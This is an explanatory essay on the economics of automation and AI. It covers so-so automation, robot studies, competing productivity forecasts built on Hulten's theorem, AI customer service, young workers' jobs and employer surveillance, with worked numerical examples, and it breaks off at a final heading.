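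The so-so machine cut the factory's wage bill by nearly a tenth, while the very good one, which took over the same work, raised it slightly.

If the elasticity is 1, customers spend the same amount on the good whatever its price, and both machines reduce the wage bill.

| | Before | So-so machine | Very good machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the machine's work, per unit | none | $5.70 | $0.60 |
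| Price of the good | $100 | $99.70 | $94.60 |
| Labour share | 60% | 54.2% | 57.1% |
| Customers' spending, elasticity 2 | $100 | $100.30 | $105.70 |
| Wage bill, elasticity 2 | $60 | $54.30 | $60.30 |
| Customers' spending, elasticity 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Wage bill, elasticity 1 | $60 | $54.20 | $57.10 |

With an elasticity of 1, even a free machine would leave the wage bill at only $57.40. A machine can make up for the lost tasks only if customers are quite responsive, which in this example means an elasticity of at least 1.7.

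Klinova and Korinek argue that tools meant to help workers can also reduce employment. If AI lets each worker produce 10 per cent more, the firm needs fewer people for the same output. Whether it keeps all its workers depends on how far it cuts its price and how much more customers then buy. In their simple case, it keeps them if the price elasticity of demand is at least 1. The threshold is higher for the factory because wages are only 60 per cent of its costs, so needing a tenth less labour can lower its price by at most 6 per cent.

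### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission is the rest of the economy. With an elasticity of 2, customers spend $5.70 more on the good once the very good machine arrives. Unless their incomes have risen, they must spend $5.70 less on other things, and the people who make those things lose work. The $60.30 therefore applies only to one factory's workers. If the elasticity is below 1, customers spend less on the good, and other industries gain.

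The example also leaves out the people who make and maintain the machine, whose wages are part of the $5.70. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) cites figures showing that about two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot goes to specialised local firms that install, program and maintain it. A so-so machine may well support more of these jobs than a very good one, though the workers it displaced probably won't get them.

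Wage rates are fixed in the example, but in practice some of the damage would come as lower pay rather than lost jobs. A firm with few competitors might also keep the saving instead of cutting its price. The example also includes no new tasks for workers. If the factory started a repair service and paid people $6 to run it, the reinstatement effect would bring the wage bill back to $60.30 even with the so-so machine.

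Even so-so automation may eventually raise wages. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019) that new technology will raise average wages in the long run if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they generally have. When machines are profitable, people invest in more of them until the return falls back to normal, and by then most of the benefit has gone to workers.

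But it raises them by roughly the $0.30 it saved, compared with about $5.40 for the very good machine, and the people who used to earn the $6 may see none of it. Caselli and Manning's result is a good reason to doubt that so-so automation makes workers as a whole permanently poorer. It is a much weaker defense of such automation, which on their account disrupts people's lives for a very small gain.

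Investment does not necessarily favour the better machine either. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes a model in which automation can pay for its own expansion even when further automation lowers total output. This happens if automation moves enough income to the owners of machines, whose savings finance more machines.

### Checkouts, phone menus and chatbots

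Robohub's *Study: Automation drives income inequality*, a report on Acemoglu and Restrepo's research, lists self-checkout machines and call-centre systems alongside assembly-line equipment as examples of automation. Self-checkout is often the first example people give of so-so automation, but it fits the definition awkwardly because much of the task has moved from a paid cashier to an unpaid customer. The machine takes the payment, while the customer does most of the scanning.

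Self-checkout saves the shop a wage, but how much society saves depends on the customer's time. A shopper is better off spending two more minutes scanning if it means three fewer minutes queueing, but not if a cashier was free.

The shop's own saving can be small too. Adrian Beck, a criminologist who studies retail losses, reported in 2022 that self-checkout accounted for as much as 23 per cent of shops' unexplained losses. In 2023 the English supermarket chain Booths decided to remove the machines from nearly all its stores. Self-checkout seems to have failed at Booths, but most large chains have kept it, which suggests that it saves them money, though perhaps not much.

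Automated phone menus can be worse than so-so. Suppose a company dismisses 15 operators, who together worked 30,000 hours a year, and a million callers a year then lose two minutes each pressing buttons, or more than 33,000 hours in total. The company's accounts show higher productivity because it pays for the operators' time but not the callers'. Other menus send people to the right department faster than an operator could. Judging either kind requires counting the callers' time, which national productivity statistics leave out.

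AI customer service is the hardest of these cases because the technology is changing quickly. In 2021, Klinova and Korinek analyzed the effects of customer service chatbots. The chatbots would displace agents in the United States, India, the Philippines and elsewhere. The new jobs, for software engineers and sales staff, would be fewer and would mostly require a degree. A company using chatbots would also need less office space and fewer workstations, so its suppliers would lose some work. Lower prices might bring in more customers and create more jobs across the company, but probably not many more for support agents.

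The saving depends heavily on how often the software fails. Suppose a human agent costs $5 a call and the AI costs $1. If the AI takes every call, resolves 60 per cent of them and passes the rest to a person, the average cost is $3, a saving of 40 per cent. If the calls it passes on then take 50 per cent longer, because the callers are annoyed or only the difficult problems are left, the average cost rises to $4 and the saving falls to 20 per cent. An AI that resolved 95 per cent of calls would save more than 70 per cent, even if the calls it passed on took 50 per cent longer.

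The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again. Automation that had seemed very productive then looked closer to so-so. Better models could change that, so a verdict on AI customer service from 2024 or 2025 may already be out of date.

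Even excellent software might not help customer support agents. Support is a small part of what most products cost, so making it much cheaper barely lowers their prices, and few people buy more of a product because its support has improved.

### Robots in American labour markets

Economists' best evidence on displacement comes from industrial robots, partly because robots are easy to count. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an industry federation's figures on robots in 19 industries and divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. They measured each zone's exposure by combining the growth of robots in each industry with the share of the zone's workers employed in that industry beforehand, so a town that built cars was far more exposed than a holiday resort.

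A simple comparison of such towns could mislead, since an American industry might buy robots because it was already struggling. To reduce this problem, the two economists predicted American exposure to robots from their spread in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They then compared changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to other zones. The most exposed zones had not been doing unusually badly before 1990, and the result held when the economists left out Detroit or allowed for Chinese imports. Zones whose industries invested heavily in computers or other equipment did not suffer similar losses, which is important to the theory because it holds that only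 machines that take over tasks displace workers.

Other parts of the country gain when robots make goods cheaper or earn profits for shareholders. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use their model to account for these gains, which reduced the estimated loss to 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in all. One more robot per thousand workers lowered national wages by 0.42 per cent. The two economists advise more caution about these national estimates than about the local ones. Both effects are also fairly small compared with that of trade. The local effect of Chinese imports on employment was about two and a half times as large.

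According to the model, about two-thirds of the local fall in demand for labour came from businesses outside the factories, such as shops, builders and personal services, which lost custom when factory workers had less to spend. A town would suffer in the same way if a plant closed because of foreign competition. Government spending or lower interest rates might therefore have prevented some of the job losses, even with the same machines in use.

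Robots are an odd example of so-so automation, though, because they can save a lot of money. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed, based on industry evidence, that a robot cuts the cost of a task by about 30 per cent. In the factory example, a machine with that saving would cost $4.20, and with an elasticity of 2 the wage bill would fall from $60 to about $56. So robots can be well worth buying and still reduce the demand for labour, as the formula implies.

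In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, a considerable gain. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

Results also differ by country. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that robots displaced manufacturing work in Germany, but new service jobs fully offset the losses. Many existing workers took on new tasks in the same plants, and the harm fell mostly on young people entering the labour market. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito found in *Robots and Employment* (2024) that one more robot per thousand workers raised local employment by 2.2 per cent.

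The American losses are probably real, but they are a poor guide to robots' effects elsewhere. Export markets, training and employers' habits seem to matter about as much as the technology.

### When the firms that automate hire more people

Firms that buy robots usually grow, which seems to contradict the American results. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers employed more people after adopting robots, but their competitors shrank, and more robots were associated with fewer jobs across whole industries. Of the 55,390 firms studied, only 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these were large firms that accounted for 20 per cent of manufacturing employment. Their productivity rose after adoption and their labour share fell.

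For example, suppose a town has ten bakeries that each employ 100 people and sell 100 cakes a day. One bakery buys a machine that cuts the labour needed for each cake by 10 per cent. The bakery lowers its price and sells 130 cakes a day, so it needs 130 × 0.9 = 117 people and hires 17. If the lower price raises the town's total sales by only 3 cakes a day, the other nine bakeries sell 27 fewer cakes and need 27 fewer people. The town loses ten bakery jobs even though the bakery that automated hired more people.

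A researcher who compared the automated bakery with the others would see employment rise by 17 per cent there and fall by 3 per cent in the rest, and might conclude that the machine created many jobs. Timing is also a problem, since a firm may buy robots because its orders are already growing.

The French evidence is mixed. In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020), Philippe Aghion and colleagues also used French data, from 1994 to 2015, but their measure of automation covered more than robots. They found that automation raised employment in plants, firms and whole industries, even for unskilled industrial workers. At the industry level, employment clearly rose only where firms faced international competition.

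That exception may explain how the two French results fit together. When an industry sells abroad, many of the competitors who lose work are foreign, and their losses don't appear in French statistics. In the bakery example, the other nine bakeries would be in Italy. A government that cares mainly about jobs at home could reasonably want its exporters to automate quickly. But countries cannot all win customers from one another, so the French gains are weak evidence of how automation affects workers worldwide.

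Restrepo (2024) reviewed this research in *Automation* and found wide qualitative support for the displacement effect. His reading seems fair, although he helped write much of the literature. Most of these studies find that some workers lose tasks to machines, but they disagree about whether enough work appears elsewhere to replace those tasks.

### Wages and the missing new tasks

Automation can widen the gaps between workers even if total employment holds up. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo used the same 500 groups of workers and the same years as in their study of rents, but compared pay between the groups instead of within them. They estimated how many tasks each group had lost based on how far the labour share had fallen in the industries where its members worked and how much of their work in those industries was routine. Young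 men without a high-school diploma who worked in car plants, for example, had lost many tasks, while women with postgraduate degrees had lost very few.

Groups that lost more tasks had much slower wage growth. According to Robohub, Acemoglu said task loss alone explains 50 to 70 per cent of the change in inequality between groups. The two economists estimated that automation lowered real wages by 8.8 per cent for men without a high-school diploma and by 2.3 per cent for women without one. The link between task loss and wage growth held after they allowed for weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms.

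The same calculations implied that automation had raised national productivity by only a few per cent over 36 years. If correct, that would be so-so automation on a national scale, with a large effect on the distribution of earnings and a small effect on their total. But Acemoglu and Restrepo again assumed that automation cut the cost of each task by about 30 per cent, so the small gain partly results from that assumption. Their evidence that automation changed relative wages is much stronger than their evidence that it raised productivity only slightly.

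*Automation and New Tasks* traces the history of reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo used each industry's labour share to break down the growth of the American wage bill. After removing changes that wages and the price of capital could explain, they counted any remaining fall in an industry's labour share as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two nearly cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 per cent. Over those thirty years, the difference added up to roughly a tenth of labour demand.

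This method does not directly track tasks moving from people to machines. If a labour share fell because a union collapsed or a few very profitable firms took over an industry, that fall could also count as displacement. The economists checked their estimates against separate measures of automation and new work, and found that industries with more robots and more routine jobs had more displacement. These checks make the broad pattern credible, but they do not show that the annual percentages are precise. If an industry automated some tasks and created others in the same few years, the method measures only the net change, so both effects may be larger than estimated.

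Slower productivity growth held back the wage bill more than the change in tasks did. Productivity growth added about 2.4 per cent a year to the demand for labour in the earlier period and about 1.5 per cent in the later one, a loss of 0.9 points. The gap between displacement and reinstatement widened by only about a third of a point. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that the two are linked, because so-so machines displace many workers but produce little productivity growth. But someone who thinks, as Robert Gordon does, that productivity slowed because the gains from the great inventions had run out could accept all these numbers and still regard so-so automation as a secondary cause of workers' troubles.

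## How productive AI will be

Robots spread over decades, so economists could measure their effects on output and pay. The claim that AI's productivity gains will be modest has rested largely on a forecast by Acemoglu (2025) in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Total factor productivity is output for given amounts of labour and capital, so it excludes growth that comes from buying more machines.

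### The 2024 calculation

The forecast applies a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If some of an economy's work becomes cheaper, the whole economy gains by the size of the saving multiplied by that work's share of total costs. Suppose packing makes up 5 per cent of a bakery's costs and a new machine does it for a fifth less. The bakery's costs fall by a fifth of 5 per cent, or 1 per cent, however clever the machine is. For a country,

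gain in productivity = share of work affected × average cost saving.

Acemoglu used a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, that rated how much language models could speed up thousands of tasks in American jobs. He calculated that the tasks exposed to AI made up 19.9 per cent of the economy. To estimate how much of this work would be worth automating, he used a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which found that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of the exposed work. He assumed the same share for AI in general over ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all work.

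For the saving, he averaged two experiments. Customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour, and professionals using ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 per cent faster. The average is 27 per cent. But this is a saving on labour, which is only about 53.5 per cent of the cost of the affected work, so the total cost falls by 14.4 per cent. Then

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent.

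That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. In a $30 trillion economy, the cumulative gain would still be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade.

Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if it has a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances and a doctor may never learn whether the diagnosis was correct. He judged that roughly a quarter of the affected work was hard and assumed AI would save only a quarter as much on it. This lowers the total to about 0.53 per cent.

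Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes in an economy where prices reflect true costs. The condition on prices is hard to reconcile with the critics' own second premise. If firms automate partly to avoid paying worker rents, some of their savings are a transfer from workers rather than a gain for society, and the 0.66 per cent estimate would be too high for a different reason.

### Changing the inputs

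The result is very sensitive to the inputs because it is their product. If half of all work is exposed and the other inputs stay the same, the gain is 1.7 per cent. If instead firms automate four-fifths of the exposed work, rather than 23 per cent, the gain is 2.3 per cent. If only the cost saving changes, to 30 per cent, the gain is 1.4 per cent. No single change would transform an economy, but all three together give a gain of 12 per cent (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3), which is 18 times Acemoglu's figure.

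The critics' own research centre, the MIT Stone Center, has published an online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, that sets Acemoglu's inputs beside two rival sets and lets readers choose their own. One set comes from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who in 2024 used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a gain ten times as large. The other comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

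| | Work exposed | Share of that automated | Cost saving | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 23% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 18% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 27% | 3.1% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 48% | 13.4% in six years |

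The definitions differ slightly between the papers, and the savings in the table already allow for labour's share of costs. Korinek and colleagues offer their rows as scenarios and do not predict which will happen.

Larger gains in experiments do not by themselves show that AI will make the whole economy much more productive. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, projected a productivity gain of 175 per cent, and put it into Acemoglu's formula, which gave a gain of about 20 per cent over ten years. But the calculation left out the step for whether automation is profitable. Including that step alone would reduce the result to 4.6 per cent. The calculation also treated a gain in output as a cost saving. Someone who produces 175 per cent more in an hour needs 64 per cent less time for the same work, and no saving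 can exceed 100 per cent. With both corrections, the gain is between 1.7 and 2.6 per cent, depending on how much more of the cheaper work firms do.

The share of work that AI affects matters more for productivity than how well AI does that work. Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6 per cent of work. Even if AI did all of that work at no cost, productivity would rise by less than 5 per cent.

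### What the models can do now

Acemoglu's inputs come from early systems. The support agents' assistant and the version of ChatGPT in the writing experiment both predate GPT-4, and the 23 per cent figure comes from a study of image-recognition software. In that study, Svanberg and colleagues mostly considered firms that would have to pay for their own vision system. Firms can use a language model by subscribing to an existing one, so the 23 per cent figure may be the most outdated input.

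The writing tasks in the ChatGPT experiment were meant to take people 20 to 30 minutes. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

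The economic value of an AI with a long time horizon depends heavily on how easily someone can tell its good work from its bad. Suppose an AI attempts a job that would take an engineer 27 hours, and succeeds half the time. If the engineer needs three hours to check the result and must redo failures from scratch, the job takes 16.5 hours of human time on average, a saving of 39 per cent before paying for the AI. If checking takes ten hours, the saving falls to 13 per cent.

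Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than his numbers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's tests also required models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has an equivalent test for a good research direction.

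AI's achievements in mathematics are also consistent with the distinction. In 2026 OpenAI's AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. The problem was extraordinarily difficult for people, but mathematics is an easy task to learn in Acemoglu's sense because proofs can be checked. The category of easy tasks, which seemed to consist of routine emails and support calls, now includes some of the most demanding intellectual work, and an average saving of 27 per cent looks far too low for parts of it.

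### Productivity so far

National statistics have not yet settled the dispute. American output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent on average since 1947.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, concluded that the pickup in productivity mostly predated generative AI and that AI's effect on total productivity was still small. Most American firms were using AI only lightly or not at all. But the four economists thought large and lasting effects were likely, because AI has the traits of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further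 inventions.

Carl Benedikt Frey was more pessimistic in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He pointed to a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. At the end of 2025, it showed productivity growing by only 0.2 per cent over the year.

These figures could not confirm Acemoglu's forecast even if it were exactly right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate for the same year that was 0.3 points lower than the revised one, a difference more than four times the yearly effect Acemoglu predicted. The quarterly figure changed even more, from the annual rate of 3.6 per cent in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) to 4.9 per cent. The statistics could reveal a boom as large as some AI companies expect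 if it lasted a few years, but so far they are compatible with almost any smaller forecast.

### What Acemoglu held in mid-2026

Acemoglu's estimates had changed little by June 2026. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that he expected AI to profitably automate about 5 per cent of tasks over the decade, raising productivity by about 0.55 per cent and GDP by 1 to 1.5 per cent. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in more equipment.

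In July Acemoglu told Tyler Cowen, an economist who is much more optimistic about AI, that he would raise his estimates "a little bit, but not radically". In the interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he said that the models had advanced faster than he expected, but that the applications built on them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He acknowledged that AI agents might help produce off-the-shelf software for small and medium-sized firms within two or three years, and said this would be a game-changer.

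Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as computers did in the late 1990s. Acemoglu replied that this would be amazing, but that the computer boom had followed twenty years of investment. He expected one or two years of very rapid growth in the decade, not ten. His own formula partly explains his caution. To add half a point a year, or about 5 per cent over the decade, AI would have to affect about 35 per cent of all work at a cost saving of 14.4 per cent.

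He told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". An AI that does office work very well but cannot repair a roof, calm a patient or run a company would leave most of the economy's costs unchanged. In an earlier MoneyWeek interview, *No need to run from the robots*, he said his figures would prove "massive underestimates" if AGI arrived within two or three years, as some in the industry claimed it would, but he did not expect it within five to ten.

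His forecast therefore depends on a condition that is now harder to take for granted. It still seems reasonable to expect many firms to adopt AI slowly, but 5 per cent seems a much less reasonable central estimate of affected work now that models can do day-long software projects they could not attempt when he wrote the paper. A gain of several per cent over the decade now looks more plausible than one below 1 per cent, though this is a judgement about the inputs rather than a measured result.

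### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu's paper distinguishes four ways AI can raise productivity. AI can take over more tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, improve machines that already do a task, or create new tasks and products. His estimate of 0.66 per cent mainly covers the first two. The critical essay *contra acemoglu on ai* begins from these four ways.

A formula based on savings in existing work cannot count the value of products that don't exist yet. In 1900, such a calculation might have estimated how much cheaper electric light was than gas, but it would have missed the refrigerator. Acemoglu largely agrees that AI could lead to valuable new products, but he doubts whether the industry is trying to create them. He told Lichtenberg that new tasks were the real route to making AI complement people, and gave podcasts as an example of a product that greatly expanded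 the demand for news. He also warned in MoneyWeek that some new products, such as social media, can be very profitable and still leave people worse off, so even a correct GDP forecast might overstate the benefit.

The formula gives a single increase in the level of productivity. But if AI speeds up research, it can raise the growth rate, and the gains accumulate. Suppose productivity normally grows by 1 per cent a year, and better research raises this to 1.2 per cent. After ten years, productivity is about 2 per cent higher than it would have been, which is three times Acemoglu's estimate.

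METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to a summary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

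AI research may also be unusually easy to speed up because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, whereas a new drug still has to go through trials in patients. If AI makes half of a 100-week project ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the project takes 55 weeks. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would still take 50 weeks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which such bottlenecks slow growth even when AI can automate both research and production.

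If machines could do nearly all work, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth, and the economy could grow as fast as it could build more machines. Hulten's theorem is meant for small changes, so it would be a poor guide in this case. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Their modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth, so the same model can produce either side's forecast.

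Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are growing extremely fast but consider annual growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. After ten years, this would make the economy between a fifth and a third larger than it would be with 2 per cent growth. Moll and Imas therefore reject the industry's boldest predictions but still expect far more from AI than Acemoglu does.

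### Young workers' jobs

The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is reducing young people's employment is mixed. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in firms' total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. Carollo and colleagues found some effect on early-career workers in the United States and small, mixed effects overall. Automation would probably hurt young workers first, because a firm can stop hiring juniors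 long before it dismisses anyone. However, higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could produce a similar pattern.

### Small gains and large ones

If Acemoglu's forecast is right, the criticism that AI is a so-so technology is largely correct, but AI also does less damage to jobs, because software that affects 5 per cent of work cannot displace most of the workforce. He accepted much of this in MoneyWeek, where he said that AI was less likely to create a large and visible group of losers like the men without degrees whom robots displaced. His warning to Lichtenberg about revolutions applied to a different future, in which 30 or 40 per cent of new graduates could not find work.

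AI would best fit the idea of so-so automation if it took over a large share of work but saved little on it, an outcome that Acemoglu's 2024 calculation does not describe. If AI took over 40 per cent of all work but cut its cost by only 5 per cent, productivity would rise by 2 per cent while a very large number of people lost tasks. This could happen if firms adopted AI widely because competitors did, or because it weakened their employees' bargaining position, and then spent most of the savings on checking its work.

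Large productivity gains would weaken the charge that AI is a so-so technology, but they would not necessarily protect workers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Output would have to be a third larger just to keep workers' total pay the same, and the income of capital owners would then have risen by more than 80 per cent. On the official measure, the American labour share had already fallen to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, though nobody has shown that AI is the reason.

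If AI proves much more productive than Acemoglu forecasts, the people who own the most productive machines would have far more money to influence governments, and employers would need fewer workers whose strikes could threaten them. Acemoglu's case for public control does not depend on his low forecast. In the exchange that Gans collected, he wrote that if anything is "half as important as AI is said to be", democratic voice is essential.

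## Surveillance of workers and citizens

Employers can also use AI surveillance to cut pay without replacing anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues call automation "a mixed bag" but workplace surveillance "far more pernicious". The theory of tasks does not cover this harm, because a closely watched worker still does the same tasks. Governments can use much the same software on their citizens.

The idea of surveilling workers is much older than AI. Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) pointed out in *Power and Progress*, a lecture that preceded their book of the same name, that Samuel Bentham first proposed the panopticon for factories. The panopticon is a circular building in which one central guard can watch everybody, and people now remember it as a prison that his brother Jeremy proposed in 1791.

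### Paying well or watching closely

An employer who can't see everything workers do can get them to work hard by paying them so well that they don't want to risk losing the money, or by watching them so closely that anyone who slacks is likely to get caught. Acemoglu and Newman analysed this choice in *The labor market and corporate structure*, long before employers had AI, and Acemoglu applied the argument to AI in *Harms of AI*.

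Let w be the hourly wage, e what an hour of hard work costs the worker in effort, and q the chance that the employer catches a worker who slacks. In a simple version, a worker who gets caught loses the hour's pay. Someone who works hard ends up with w − e, while someone who slacks can expect (1 − q) × w. Hard work is the better choice if

w ≥ e ÷ q.

Suppose a warehouse worker produces $50 of value an hour when working hard, and the effort costs the worker $10. With ordinary supervision, the chance of catching a slacker is 40 per cent, so the warehouse has to pay $25. If it could raise that chance to 50 per cent, it would have to pay only $20. Extra supervisors would cost $6 an hour for each worker, more than the $5 they would save, so the warehouse does not hire them. Then a company offers AI cameras that do the same job for $2. (Assume that the worker's next best job, which is just as tiring,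 pays $18, so the worker stays.)

| Per hour | Before | With AI cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Value produced | $50 | $50 |
| Chance of catching a slacker | 40% | 50% |
| Wage | $25 | $20 |
| Cost of the cameras | none | $2 |
| Left for the owner | $25 | $28 |

Suppose a firm spends $2 on cameras to monitor a worker, which lets it cut the worker's pay by $5. The worker loses $5 and the owner gains $3, but output stays the same because the worker was already working hard. Acemoglu and Newman call monitoring a type of "rent-seeking", which means spending resources to get a bigger share of what exists, and they conclude that firms spend too much on it. Worker rents, or pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, can give an employer a reason to automate a job, but here the employer takes most of the rent and keeps the worker.

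Cheaper monitoring is not always wasteful. If the warehouse had already been paying $6 for supervisors, the cameras would save $4 an hour without changing wages. If the cameras cost almost nothing, the waste would disappear, leaving a transfer of $5 from workers to owners that someone could call unfair but not inefficient.

Monitoring can also make a job possible. Suppose someone works from home, where the employer has only a 10 per cent chance of catching a slacker. The employer would then need to pay $100 an hour for work worth $50, so nobody gets the job. With software that raises the chance to 50 per cent, the employer can offer the job at $20 an hour.

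In the model, high wages can replace close monitoring, whatever the reason wages are high. If a union or a minimum wage kept the warehouse's pay at $25 an hour, the cameras would save it no money, so it would have no reason to buy them. Acemoglu and Newman found that rules that raise wages can therefore increase net output. The drawback is that the warehouse would not hire people whose work was worth between $22 and $25 an hour, whom it would have hired with the cameras.

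Amazon does not fit this pattern well. It is known for monitoring workers closely, yet Acemoglu acknowledged in Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI's Risks* (2021) that it "pays a much higher wage". The higher wage may compensate workers for a hard and closely timed job. If so, some of the extra pay is not a rent, and monitoring has made the job worse without lowering its pay.

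### Empowerment Companion and Amazon Flex

A start-up developed Empowerment Companion, the assistant for cleaners, with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It reads a cleaner's work orders, gives prompts suited to that person and repeats them if necessary. It can recommend a product for a stubborn grease stain and show a video of how to use it. It checks the finished work by camera and sends the cleaner back if something does not meet the contract.

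Acemoglu and colleagues think the assistant for cleaners differs from Flex, Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers, in "intention rather than technology". The assistant's developers want to support cleaners' autonomy and confidence, whereas Flex appears to be meant for central control. But intention is a poor way to tell such tools apart, since a cleaner can't see it and a new manager can change it. Whatever the developers intended, a camera that records an unfinished floor makes it easier to catch a slack cleaner, and so lowers the wage the employer needs to pay. The three economists list savings on monitoring among the assistant's possible benefits to employers.

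It would be more useful to know who sees the picture of the floor and what they can do with it. The assistant is an elaborate checklist if only the cleaner sees the picture, but it is very close to Flex if a manager uses it to rank cleaners and cut the hours of the slowest. A union or an inspector could check who sees the picture and how they use it, and an employment contract could specify what is allowed.

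*Between Dystopia and Utopia*, a reply to Acemoglu in Boston Review, objected that low-wage workers already faced more surveillance and strict control of their time. It argued that employers mostly present automation as an ultimatum, so it matters who negotiates the terms on which people work with AI.

The 2026 paper's example of outright surveillance is Teleperformance, a call-centre company, in Colombia. Software there analysed live video and sound from cameras in employees' homes. It logged people as idle if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers screenshots of anyone eating at the desk or looking at a phone. This account comes from a 2021 press report, so the practice may have changed. A call centre can already record every call and count the problems each agent solves, so screenshots of employees eating add little useful information. The cameras might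 still have had a legitimate use, such as stopping agents from photographing customers' card details.

### Output and health

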